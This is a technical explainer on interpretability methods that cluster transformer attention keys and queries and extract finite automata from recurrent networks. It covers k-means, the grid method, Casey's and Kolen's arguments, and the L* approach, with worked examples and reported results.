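# Explaining transformer attention by clustering its keys and queries

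## How attention works and how its vectors can be grouped into clusters

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network for processing sequences. A transformer's characteristic part is the attention head, which moves information from some positions in the sequence to others. How much a head moves, and from where, depends on comparisons between vectors (lists of numbers). These numbers vary continuously, so nobody can write down every comparison a head might make. One way around this is to collect the vectors, cluster them into a modest number of groups and replace each vector with its group's average. The comparisons then have finitely many outcomes, which fit in a table. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, call this kind of description a "discrete case analysis". They place it in a long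 line of work that extracted discrete rules from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

### What an attention head computes

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, adds a vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The heads and the feed-forward network add their outputs to the vector already at each position. A language model uses the final vector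 at the last position to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

A head begins with the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ and multiplies it by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what information is relevant at position $i$. The key $k_i$ encodes the information at position $i$ that queries are matched against, and the value $v_i$ holds the content that the head can pass on. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each position had a vector of 512 numbers. Each attention layer had eight heads, and within a head each query, key and value had 64 numbers.

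To compare position $i$ with position $j$, the head takes the dot product of query and key: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The result is the attention score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$. The softmax function then turns the scores of one query into weights,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}},$$

which are all positive and add up to one. Only differences between scores matter here. A key that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, whatever the two scores are. The weights of all the queries together make up the attention pattern. The head finally adds up the values in proportion to their weights, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and one more learned matrix converts the sum into the head's output.

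With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole calculation up to that last matrix fits on one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. The divisor is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so for keys of 64 numbers a typical score before division is around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights. A constant divisor doesn't change what a head can compute, since it can be absorbed into $W_Q$, and papers on interpretation often leave it out. Language models also block attention to later positions by setting those scores to minus infinity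 before the softmax.

Clustering a head's keys and queries can explain only part of what the head does. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that the choice of positions from which a head moves information is completely separable from what it moves. Queries and keys determine the attention pattern, while $W_V$ and the output matrix determine the content. Even a perfect account of a head's keys and queries would therefore explain only where its information comes from, and explaining what it moves requires studying the values as well.

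### Sorting vectors with k-means

Suppose an investigator runs a model on a sample of text and stores every key that one head produces. Friedman and colleagues did this with 1,000 training sequences. The standard tool for sorting such a collection is k-means. The user picks the number of clusters (the k of the name, which has nothing to do with keys), and the algorithm, as Arthur and Vassilvitskii, in *k-means++*, set it out, runs as follows:

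1. Choose k starting centres, usually at random from the data.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move every centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. This mean is the cluster's centroid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

The procedure tries to make one quantity small, the total squared distance between the points and their nearest centres:

$$\varphi = \sum_{x} \min_{c} \lVert x - c \rVert^2.$$

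Step 2 cannot raise $\varphi$, because each point goes to the closest centre on offer. Step 3 cannot raise it either, and the reason also explains why the mean is the natural stand-in for a cluster. For a set $S$ of points with mean $c$, and any other candidate $z$,

$$\sum_{x \in S} \lVert x - z \rVert^2 = \sum_{x \in S} \lVert x - c \rVert^2 + |S| \cdot \lVert c - z \rVert^2,$$

so every candidate other than the mean does worse. There are only finitely many ways to divide the points into k groups, and $\varphi$ never goes up, so the process must come to a halt. The alternation is older than machine learning. Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, which he had presented in part in 1957, proposed it for choosing a small set of voltages to represent a continuous signal.

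The algorithm can halt without finding the best clusters. Arthur and Vassilvitskii generated 10,000 points in 25 tight, well-separated clumps and asked for 25 clusters. Over 20 runs with random starting centres, $\varphi$ averaged about 48,000. With better starting centres, it averaged about 16. A random start often leaves two clumps sharing one centre, and the algorithm can never split them. *k-means++* instead draws the starting centres one at a time, favouring points far from the centres already drawn (the probability is proportional to the squared distance). This guarantees an average $\varphi$ within a factor of $8(\ln k + 2)$ of the best possible.

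A poor clustering is arguably worse for explanation than for data compression, where it only makes the error somewhat larger, because a reader may mistake an accident of the starting centres for a fact about the head. $\varphi$ alone also can't be used to choose the number of clusters, since the best attainable $\varphi$ falls as k grows and reaches zero once every distinct point has its own cluster. And k-means returns k clusters whether the points form 25 clumps or a smooth, featureless cloud, so the fact that it returned clusters is no evidence that the head has discrete categories.

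### Two meanings of quantisation

Vector quantisation replaces a vector with the nearest member of a finite set. The set is called the codebook, and its members are called codes. Given a codebook $\{c_1, \ldots, c_K\}$, the quantiser maps a vector $x$ to the $c_j$ that minimises $\lVert x - c_j \rVert^2$. If the codebook comes from k-means, the codes are the cluster centroids. Rounding to the nearest whole number is a simpler form of quantisation, and Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, give it as the oldest example. Rounding treats each number separately, which Makhoul and colleagues (1985), in *Vector Quantization in Speech Coding*, call scalar quantisation. They use the term vector quantisation only when a block of numbers is replaced jointly.

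In machine learning, "quantisation" more often refers to storing a model's weights with fewer bits. *QTALE* (2026), a method for running language models more efficiently, illustrates the usual gain in memory, where converting weights from the normal 16 bits to 4-bit integers makes a model up to four times smaller. This doesn't make the model easier to understand, because a vector of 64 4-bit numbers still has $16^{64}$ possible values, whereas a vector drawn from a codebook of twenty codes has only twenty.

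The two practices overlap in technique. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) applies vector quantisation to the keys and values that a language model keeps in memory while it generates text, and describes k-means as the typical way to learn the codebook. Someone interpreting attention would use the same arithmetic, but for a different purpose. A codebook for compression has to take up little memory and be accurate enough, but nobody needs to know what its codes represent.

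### From clusters to a table of cases

To apply this to a head, Friedman and colleagues cluster its keys and queries separately, then replace each key and query with its nearest cluster centre before calculating the attention pattern. They leave the rest of the network unchanged. The resulting simplified model can be run on any input and compared with the original.

Suppose there are $m$ query centroids $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ and $n$ key centroids $b_1, \ldots, b_n$. Every score in the simplified head is then one of the numbers

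$$T_{rs} = a_r \cdot b_s,$$

and these form a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Ten query clusters and twelve key clusters give 120 entries, however much text the model reads. The investigator looks at which tokens fall into each cluster and tries to name what they share. If a row turned out to hold closing brackets and its highest entry stood in a column of opening brackets, one could state a rule: at a closing bracket, this head draws mainly on opening brackets.

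"Mainly" needs some care, because the table holds scores and the weights depend on the rest of the sequence too. If a sequence offers $N_t$ keys from cluster $t$, then a query in cluster $r$ gives each single key in cluster $s$ the weight

$$\frac{e^{T_{rs}}}{\sum_t N_t \, e^{T_{rt}}}.$$

A key that scores two points below the top-scoring key gets about a seventh of its weight, but ten such keys together get more weight than the top-scoring key. To read the table correctly, we therefore need to know how many keys are in each cluster as well as the table's entries.

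The formula also gives any two keys in the same cluster the same weight. If a head picks the latest of several similar tokens, clustering can preserve that behavior only if the clusters distinguish early positions from late ones. This is possible in the original transformer, which adds position information to the token vectors at the start, so some of that information can reach the keys. Some later models incorporate position into the score separately, and for those the table covers only the part of the score that depends on content.

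### An example with three keys

A small example shows what merging keys keeps and discards. It has one query, (2, 0), and three keys, (1, 0.2), (0.8, −0.2) and (−1, 0), and omits the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$. With two clusters, the best k-means solution groups the first two keys, with centroid (0.9, 0), and leaves the third on its own.

| Key | Score | Weight | Score after merging | Weight after merging |
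|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 2 | 0.592 | 1.8 | 0.494 |
| (0.8, −0.2) | 1.6 | 0.397 | 1.8 | 0.494 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.011 | −2 | 0.011 |

The merger barely changes the pair's combined weight, which falls from 0.9892 to 0.9889 because the exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials. The original head favoured the first key by about three to two, whereas the simplified head weights the two equally. This hardly affects the head's output if the values at both positions carry the same content, but it changes the mixture if they carry different content.

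The same merger changes the attention weights more when the query is different. With the query (0, 5), the three scores are 1, −1 and 0, and the weights are about 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. After the merger, all three scores are 0 and every key gets a third of the weight. The strong preference for the first key disappears, and the pair's share drops from 0.755 to 0.667. This happens because k-means uses only the distances between keys. The keys differ very little in the second coordinate, but this query multiplies that difference by five. In general, replacing a key $k$ with its centroid $c$ shifts the score by $q \cdot (c - k)$, which depends on the query as much as on the distance. A low $\varphi$ therefore doesn't guarantee that merging keys preserves the attention pattern.

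Research on the method has centered on two questions. The first is whether the clusters are meaningful, which requires that a person can say what the members of a cluster have in common and that the head relies on that property. The second is whether the clustered model still behaves like the original, which researchers call faithfulness. They can measure it by running both models on the same inputs, including inputs unlike those used to form the clusters. Clusters can satisfy one requirement without satisfying the other. If every key and query has its own cluster, the copy is exact on the sampled text, but the table is as unreadable as the original head. A handful of clusters with obvious names may omit a distinction that the network depends on.

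## Reading automata out of recurrent networks by clustering their states

Recurrent networks were the usual design for processing sequences before transformers. Such a network carries one vector, the hidden state, from each symbol to the next. It has no other access to earlier symbols, so any information it keeps about them must be in that vector. From about 1989, researchers clustered these hidden states, hoping to find a small automaton inside the network.

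Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, worked with a simple version of the design. Each symbol $\sigma$ has its own set of weights $W_\sigma$, and reading $\sigma$ at step $t$ sets hidden unit $j$ to

$$x_t^j = \tanh\Big(W_\sigma^{j0} + \sum_{k=1}^{d} W_\sigma^{jk}\, x_{t-1}^k\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of hidden units, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. After the last symbol, an output unit classifies the final hidden state as accept or reject.

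The verdict concerns a formal language, which is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A language is regular if a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can recognise it. A DFA has a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a rule $\delta(q, \sigma)$ that gives exactly one next state for each state and input symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string leaves it in a state in $F$. The language of strings with an odd number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". No DFA recognises the language of strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, because the number of 0s can exceed any fixed number of states.

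A network trained on a regular language thus needs only a finite memory, and the natural guess was that it would use one region of its vector space for each state of a DFA. Cleeremans and colleagues looked for such regions in 1989. They trained networks on strings from a small finite-state machine and applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest vectors first and then joins the groups. Jacobsson (2006) reports in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* that early studies of this kind found clusters that apparently matched the machine's states. However, the researchers already knew the machine and labelled the clusters with its states, which made the match easy to see. In 1991 the same group reported a network that did its task well without any such match. Clusters alone also don't show how the network moves from one to another. Elman pointed out this gap in 1990, and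 Giles and colleagues soon filled it.

### The grid method

Giles and colleagues (1992) built the automaton by exploring the network, and Omlin and Giles took the method further in 1996. It runs as follows:

1. Cut the range of every hidden unit into q equal intervals. This divides the space of hidden states into a grid of cells.
2. Find the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state, and make it the starting state of the automaton.
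3. From that hidden state, feed the network each possible symbol and note the cell in which it lands. A cell not seen before becomes a new state of the automaton, and the vector that first landed there represents it from then on. If the cell is already known, record the transition and follow that path no further.
4. Explore the new cells in the order of their discovery (a breadth-first search) until no new ones turn up.
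5. Mark a cell as accepting if the network accepts at the vector that represents it.
6. Minimise the automaton, which means merging any states that no further input could tell apart.

The search always produces a DFA because it explores only one vector per cell, and so records only one transition per cell and symbol. Getting a DFA is therefore not evidence about the network. Another vector in the same cell might move to a different cell on the same symbol, or be accepted where the first was rejected, and the search would not detect this.

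Different values of q can give different automata, several of which may classify all the training strings correctly. To choose one, Omlin and Giles began with q = 2 and raised it until the automaton agreed with the whole training set. *State-space partition methods* (2002) gives the same criterion, the smallest q that fits. This favours simple automata, since a coarse grid has few cells to turn into states. In 1992, Omlin, Giles and Miller also varied q to judge whether a network would do well on new strings, without needing a separate test set. They took it as a sign that it would if finer grids kept producing the same automaton after minimisation.

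Extraction showed promise as a way to learn a grammar from examples. Jacobsson reports that Giles and colleagues sometimes found the extracted automaton more accurate on new strings than the network it came from. When the automaton matched the grammar that had generated the training strings, it was right on strings of every length. The group also extracted automata repeatedly while a network was learning, and in successful runs the automaton eventually became equivalent to the original one. The networks were small, though. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that Omlin and Giles used eight hidden values in their demonstrations.

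### A parity network that drifts

A made-up network with one hidden unit $h$ shows how an extracted automaton can be right where its network is wrong. The network should accept strings with an odd number of 1s. It starts at $h = -0.9$, accepts if $h$ ends above zero, and updates $h$ by

$$h \to \tanh(h + 0.3) \text{ on reading 0}, \qquad h \to \tanh(-2h) \text{ on reading 1}.$$

A negative $h$ stands for an even number of 1s so far, and a positive $h$ for an odd number. Reading a 1 flips the sign, as it should. Reading a 0 should leave the sign alone, but the added 0.3 pushes $h$ upwards each time. On the string 000, $h$ goes from −0.9 to −0.54, −0.23 and 0.07, so the network wrongly accepts a string with no 1s.

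Suppose an investigator runs the network on all 14 strings of one to three symbols. Together with the starting point this gives 15 hidden states. With two clusters, the best k-means solution puts the seven negative states in one cluster (centroid −0.72) and the eight positive ones in the other (centroid 0.71). Counting the moves between clusters gives this table:

| Cluster before | Symbol | Moves to the negative cluster | Moves to the positive cluster |
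|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Positive | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first row is a conflict because a DFA allows only one next state for each state and symbol. Schellhammer and colleagues (1998), who extracted automata from networks that predicted natural language, discarded the less frequent of two conflicting transitions. Here, transitions that stay in the negative cluster outnumber the others three to one, and keeping only those gives exactly the two-state parity automaton. This automaton rejects 000, which the network accepts in its only mistake on these strings. Discarding the rarer transition therefore helps an investigator recover the language, but it hides this mistake from anyone who wants to know what the network does.

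K-means can also stop at a slightly worse clustering that puts 0.07 in the negative cluster. The table then has no conflict to settle by vote, and you can't tell from the transitions that the network gets 000 wrong.

The grid method behaves similarly on this network. With q = 2, reading a 0 from the start leads to −0.54, which is in the same cell, so the search stops following the 0s before the state drifts across zero, and the result is again the parity automaton. Grids with q = 3 and q = 4 give the same result, and q = 5 gives three states, two of which minimisation merges. With q = 6, successive 0s lead to different cells, so the search follows them across zero, and the minimised automaton has five states and accepts 000. Omlin and Giles's rule would select q = 2, which gives the correct language, but the automaton from the finer grid matches the network more closely.

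Trained networks can drift in the same way. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) studied networks that handled short strings correctly but did poorly on long ones. Regions that at first acted as automaton states gradually degraded when the same symbol was repeated many times. The correct automaton could still be extracted from such networks.

### From cells to clusters

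A grid with q intervals for each of N hidden units has $q^N$ cells. Eight units with three intervals each give 6,561 cells, and a hundred units with only two intervals each give about $10^{30}$. In practice, a network's states fall in a small fraction of these cells, but the investigator has little control over how many. Raising q divides every unit's range more finely, including those of units that hardly affect the network's output, and the search then has to try every input symbol from every cell it reaches.

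With k-means, the number of groups doesn't depend on the number of units, and the clusters lie where hidden states occur. Zeng and colleagues (1993) gathered hidden states from a network, clustered them with k-means and ran the breadth-first search from the cluster centres. But somebody has to choose k, and *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* warns that the choice may greatly affect the result, especially if k is too small. Although k-means scales better, Jacobsson found that the original grid method was still the most widely used more than a decade later.

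Other researchers dropped the search and recorded the network's transitions while it read ordinary strings, as in the parity example. This limits the automaton to situations that occur in the data, but transitions can now conflict, with the same state and symbol leading to different next states, and some combinations of state and symbol may never come up. Manolios and Fanelli (1994) repeated the clustering from new random centres until they got a deterministic machine, though the procedure might never produce one. Schellhammer and colleagues added a "rescue state" to receive the missing transitions. Tiňo and Vojtek (1998) kept the conflicts as probabilities. In such a machine, the parity network would stay in its negative cluster on a 0 with probability three quarters, which preserves some information about the drift.

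### Casey's conditions for finding a machine

The justification for clustering hidden states came after the method was in use. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the smallest DFA for that computation, so the DFA's states are present in the network to be found.

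The conditions are strict. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* spells out what it takes for a network to behave as a finite-state machine. Each state $q_i$ of the machine needs its own region $X_i$ of hidden states, and the regions may not overlap. If the machine goes from $q_j$ to $q_i$ on symbol $\sigma$, then the network's update $f_\sigma$ must carry the whole region across:

$$f_\sigma(X_j) \subseteq X_i.$$

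The verdict must also be correct at every point in a region. In Casey's theorem, the computation is also robust to noise in the hidden state, so the regions have some thickness. A small disturbance moves a hidden state within its region without changing the machine's state.

If a DFA stays in the same state when it reads some symbol, it must stay there however many times the symbol repeats. As Tiňo and colleagues explain, Casey showed that the network must then have an attracting set for that symbol, a set towards which nearby hidden states converge. The parity network fails on long runs of 0s because its update for 0 has only one fixed point, at about 0.80, so the hidden state ends on the "odd" side wherever it began. Replacing that update with $\tanh(2h)$ corrects this, because the new update has attracting points near −0.96 and 0.96, one for each state.

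Casey's analysis also shows that, for networks of this kind, a finite number of cells is always enough to keep the regions apart, so a sufficiently fine grid will recover the automaton. It doesn't follow from the theorem that q = 2 is fine enough, or that it is safe to stop at the first automaton that fits the training strings.

One corollary was that a network with noisy hidden units can perform only finite-state computations. In *Correction to Proof*, Casey (1998) acknowledged that the original proof was technically incorrect and supplied a new one. The type of noise also matters. Rounding errors, one kind of noise that Casey's setting can represent, have a maximum size, so a thick enough region can absorb them. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and Maass and Sontag proved that networks subject to it cannot even recognise the regular language of binary strings that begin with 0. The network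 only has to remember the first symbol, but it must do so through strings of any length, and on a long enough string the noise will eventually push the hidden state out of its region.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* criticized this method before Casey's theorem appeared. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering groups hidden states that are close together, but close states may lead to different outputs later. Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units. A thousand starting points within 0.01 of a common centre gave the same output at first. After seventeen steps, some gave one output and some the other, and by fifty steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. However small the clusters are, nearby points in such a network eventually separate,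 so the transitions between clusters appear random even though the network is deterministic.

The second part of the objection is that the way an observer divides up a system can change the class of language it appears to produce. Kolen imagined a white dot on a bicycle wheel spinning at a fixed speed. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or the right and writes down l or r. One turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. Together, the strings from wheels of many speeds form a language that no DFA recognises but a context-free grammar can describe, because such grammars can match two counts. If the observer divides the wheel into three regions, each turn gives three runs of nearly equal length. No context-free grammar can match three counts, so the same wheels now produce a language one class higher.

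This is a good argument against reading a complexity class off a physical system, but a weaker one against extracting automata from a trained recogniser. A network like those Giles and colleagues studied has its own accept and reject output, which the observer can't redefine. The wheel example also gets its unbounded counts by pooling wheels of different speeds; each single wheel produces at most three different strings per turn. Jacobsson reports another reservation, from Tiňo, that Kolen discretises continuous time as well as the state space, but concedes that the underlying problem remains. Kolen allowed that the network's inner workings may not matter to an engineer who wants only the automaton and will discard the network.

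Casey's and Kolen's results are compatible. Casey's theorem applies to networks that compute like a DFA on strings of every length, even with noise. Kolen's first example requires a network that magnifies small differences until they change the output, which no network meeting Casey's conditions does. The partition problem is most severe when the system has no finite-state structure that a fine grid could recover. It remained unclear which kind of network results from training.

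Blair and Pollack tested this by starting from the network's own division of hidden states into accepted and rejected ones, then splitting a region whenever a symbol sent some of its points into one region and some into another. They proved that if the resulting machine ever becomes deterministic, it matches the network exactly. To run the procedure on a computer, they had to approximate the space with a lattice of points, so they compared results at two resolutions, 200 × 200 and 500 × 500. They took little change in the size of the largest automaton between the two as evidence of a regular language, and rapid growth as evidence of a non-regular one.

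Their seven networks each had two hidden units, and each learned one of seven sets of training strings from Tomita (1982), for which automata of two to five states exist. Once they had learned the strings, only two of the networks looked regular. For one of the other five, the largest automaton had 341 states at the coarse resolution and 881 at the fine one, and for another it had 7,123 and 39,200. With further training, two of the five became regular, but the other three still had not after 10,000 passes through the data. In one abrupt change, the weights moved by only 0.004 between two successive passes, but the largest automaton at the fine resolution shrank from 2,564 states to four.

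So success on the training strings is poor evidence that a network contains a DFA, and Kolen's worry applied to several ordinary networks. Blair and Pollack presented the comparison as strong empirical evidence, not proof, and did not claim that it would be efficient for larger networks. One of the two networks that were regular from the start poses another problem for clustering. Its hidden states looked like scattered points with no obvious clusters, so a distance-based method would have had little basis for grouping them. The procedure still extracted an automaton with seven states.

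### Jacobsson's taxonomy

Jacobsson published a taxonomy of these methods in 2005, and a very similar version appears in the thesis of the following year. Jacobsson identified four common steps, though not every method included the last: quantise the hidden states, run the network to generate states and outputs, build rules from the transitions, and minimise the result. The taxonomy sorts methods by the rules they produce, by how they quantise, and by whether they search or sample. It also lists the networks and tasks each method was tried on.

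Tiňo and Vojtek quantised the hidden states with a self-organising map, whose codes are linked so that neighbouring codes move together during fitting. Vahed and Omlin (1999) did not use the hidden states. They recorded how the network classified every string up to a given length and passed these labelled strings to an algorithm that infers an automaton from them.

| Method | Grouping of hidden states | Source of transitions | Product |
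|---|---|---|---|
| Giles and colleagues (1992) | Equal intervals | Breadth-first search | DFA |
| Zeng and colleagues (1993) | K-means | Breadth-first search | DFA |
| Manolios and Fanelli (1994) | Simple vector quantiser | Sampling | DFA |
| Schellhammer and colleagues (1998) | K-means | Sampling | Deterministic machine with a rescue state |
| Tiňo and Vojtek (1998) | Self-organising map | Sampling | Machine with transition probabilities |
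| Vahed and Omlin (1999) | None | All strings up to a set length | DFA |

Jacobsson counted eight techniques for quantising hidden states and found no study that compared them for extracting automata. The thesis also argues that researchers had wrongly judged clusters by how close together their members lie, when it matters more whether the members have the same function in the network. Jacobsson proposed building quantisers that group states by function instead of using general ones such as k-means.

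## How well the extracted automata matched the networks

Researchers can check an extracted automaton against the grammar that labelled the training strings or against the network it came from. The two checks give the same result only on strings that the network classifies correctly. Much of the published evidence compares automata with the grammar, but explaining a network requires comparing them with the network itself.

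### Clustering on the Tomita grammars

Extracted automata are usually tested on the Tomita grammars, the seven small regular languages that Blair and Pollack's training strings came from. The correct automaton for each is known. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measured how hard each grammar is by the average number of symbols one has to change to turn an accepted string into a rejected one or the reverse.

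| Grammar | Accepted strings | Average changes needed at length 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 4.00 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 4.00 |
| 3 | An odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 1.30 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 1.22 |
| 5 | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 1.00 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 1.75 |

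Changing any symbol in a string that grammar 5 accepts produces one that it rejects, so a network must use every symbol to classify strings correctly.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group, used only second-order networks, which like Blair and Pollack's have separate weights for each symbol. The group trained ten networks per grammar, each from a different random starting vector, on strings of up to 15 symbols, and clustered the hidden states with k-means. Varying k from 3 to 15 gave 130 extractions per grammar. Like Schellhammer and colleagues, they kept only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol, then minimised the resulting automaton.

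Extraction produced the correct automaton in every run on grammar 1, half the runs on grammar 3, and 75% of runs overall. Many of the runs that failed used too few clusters. The automata extracted for grammar 3, for example, have six states, which three clusters cannot yield. Once the number of clusters, k, was large enough, accuracy was high and the random starts made little difference. Wang and colleagues offered this as a reply to Kolen's objection that nearby hidden states may lead to different outputs later. It answers the objection only partly, because they trained a new network for every start, whereas Kolen was concerned with nearby states within one network.

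The 2018 comparison added four network designs. The simplest, the Elman network, adds a contribution from the new symbol to one from the old hidden state. A multiplicative integration network (MI-RNN) also multiplies the two, which approximates a second-order network. LSTMs and GRUs have gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state to keep. Wang and colleagues gave all the networks for a grammar roughly the same number of weights, trained them until they classified the training strings perfectly, and again ran 130 extractions for each network and grammar.

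On grammars 2 and 4, the automata extracted from every network design approached 100% accuracy as the number of clusters, k, grew, and second-order networks needed the fewest clusters. On grammar 2, the automata from Elman networks classified nearly every string correctly, but only about one in ten was exactly the correct automaton. On grammars 5 and 6, Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs yielded no correct automata. Second-order networks yielded correct automata on both grammars, and MI-RNNs did on grammar 6. The paper's two results sections contradict each other about MI-RNNs on grammar 5.

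Wang and colleagues suggest that a gated network may not keep its states apart in space. Its gates would then have to distinguish the states, and k-means could not, because it uses only distance. This is plausible, but their scores can't establish it, because they compare the automaton with the grammar rather than with the network. A low score could come from poor clustering or from a network that never fully learned the language.

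A high score can also be misleading. In 2017, after 70 passes through the training data, the network for grammar 4 classified every short test string correctly but got fewer than 1% of strings of length 200 right. Nearly all random strings of that length contain 000, so the network must have been accepting almost all of them. The automaton that Wang and colleagues extracted from it made no mistakes. They present such cases as an advantage, but the automaton misdescribes the network's behavior on more than 99% of the long strings.

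### Refining the partition only on demand

A fixed partition is either too coarse somewhere or needlessly fine everywhere else. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) avoided choosing a partition in advance by using L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes an automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

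L* keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, and each entry records the verdict on the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows count as one state. Once every one-symbol extension of a prefix matches an existing row, L* proposes the automaton that the table defines. A counterexample then supplies a new suffix that separates prefixes the table had treated as equal. L* therefore groups strings into states by whether they get the same verdicts with every suffix tested so far, without using the distance between vectors. This is one way to group by function, as Jacobsson had asked for.

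With a trained network as the teacher, membership queries are easy: run the string and read off the verdict. Equivalence queries are the hard part, since there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton, built from a partition of the hidden states:

1. Start with all hidden states in one region.
2. Explore the network breadth-first, as Omlin and Giles did, and follow the automaton proposed by L* in parallel.
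3. If the two automata disagree about a string, run that string through the network.
4. If the proposed automaton is wrong, return the string as a counterexample. If the partition is at fault, split the offending region and start again.

The first split is deliberately aggressive and cuts along the ten hidden units on which the conflicting states differ most. Each later split adds exactly one region by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible margin. Every counterexample has been confirmed against the network, and each state of the final automaton is justified by a concrete input, so a large automaton means the network's behaviour really is complicated.

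However, the two automata can agree and both fail to match the network, as the drifting parity network from the previous section shows. L* would propose the two-state parity automaton after its first few membership queries. To check it, the method would divide the hidden states near zero. Its search would then stop where the search on the two-interval grid did, and it would accept the automaton without testing 000, which the network misclassifies. In one of Weiss and colleagues' experiments, the method similarly settled on a two-state automaton that matched its LSTM poorly. They suggest a more aggressive first split when this happens.

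### The comparison with a grid

Weiss and colleagues tested both approaches on networks trained on randomly generated regular languages. They used the coarsest grid, with two intervals per hidden unit, which by their count still gives $2^{50}$ cells for the smallest networks. In one set of runs, three GRU networks with 50 hidden units per layer had each learned a three-symbol language that needs a five-state automaton. After 50 seconds the grid search had not finished, and the automata it had produced had 4,485, 4,497 and 4,558 states.

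An unfinished automaton lacks some transitions, so it can't classify a string that needs one of them. Coverage is the share of strings it can classify, and accuracy is the share of those strings on which it agrees with the network. The results below are averages over the three networks.

| String length | Coverage (%) | Accuracy on covered strings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
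| 10 | 50.73 | 90.52 |
| 15 | 25.26 | 91.95 |
| 50 | 2.66 | 96.25 |

The apparent recovery in accuracy at length 50 means little, because it rests on only about 80 strings if the sample was 1,000 strings per network, as in the paper's main experiments. The larger networks did worse. With 100 hidden units per layer, coverage at length 10 was 3.5%, and accuracy on the covered strings was 66.7%. With 500 units, the search covered no strings of length 10.

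On the same three small networks, the L* method took 1.7 seconds on average and returned automata of five, five and six states. These agreed with the networks on more than 99.8% of sampled strings, even at length 1,000. The method recovered exactly the target language for 36 of the 54 networks in this set of experiments.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the grid method, because it was stopped before it could finish or minimise its automata. When Weiss and colleagues gave it 1,000 seconds, the automata often grew past 60,000 states, and accuracy on covered strings was often above 99%. They note that this might show that a grid can describe the network's states well, or only that the grid had so many cells that almost every hidden state fell in a separate one. The second explanation also fits the smaller runs. A three-letter alphabet gives only 3,280 strings of up to seven symbols, so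 an automaton with 4,500 states could store each of them separately. Such an automaton would only be a record of short strings, which would explain why it fails on longer ones.

K-means did poorly on harder languages. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced parentheses scattered among letters. A DFA can recognise this language only up to a fixed depth of nesting. With up to 100 clusters, k-means produced automata that roughly matched the language to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings. The L* method reached depth 8 on both networks. It also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts, although the GRU had classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly.

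An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet within seconds L* found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. K-means returned an automaton that rejects every string. L* didn't produce an accurate automaton either. After about three minutes it proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to random, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton would fit the network. If so, the useful results are the counterexamples, which k-means doesn't provide.

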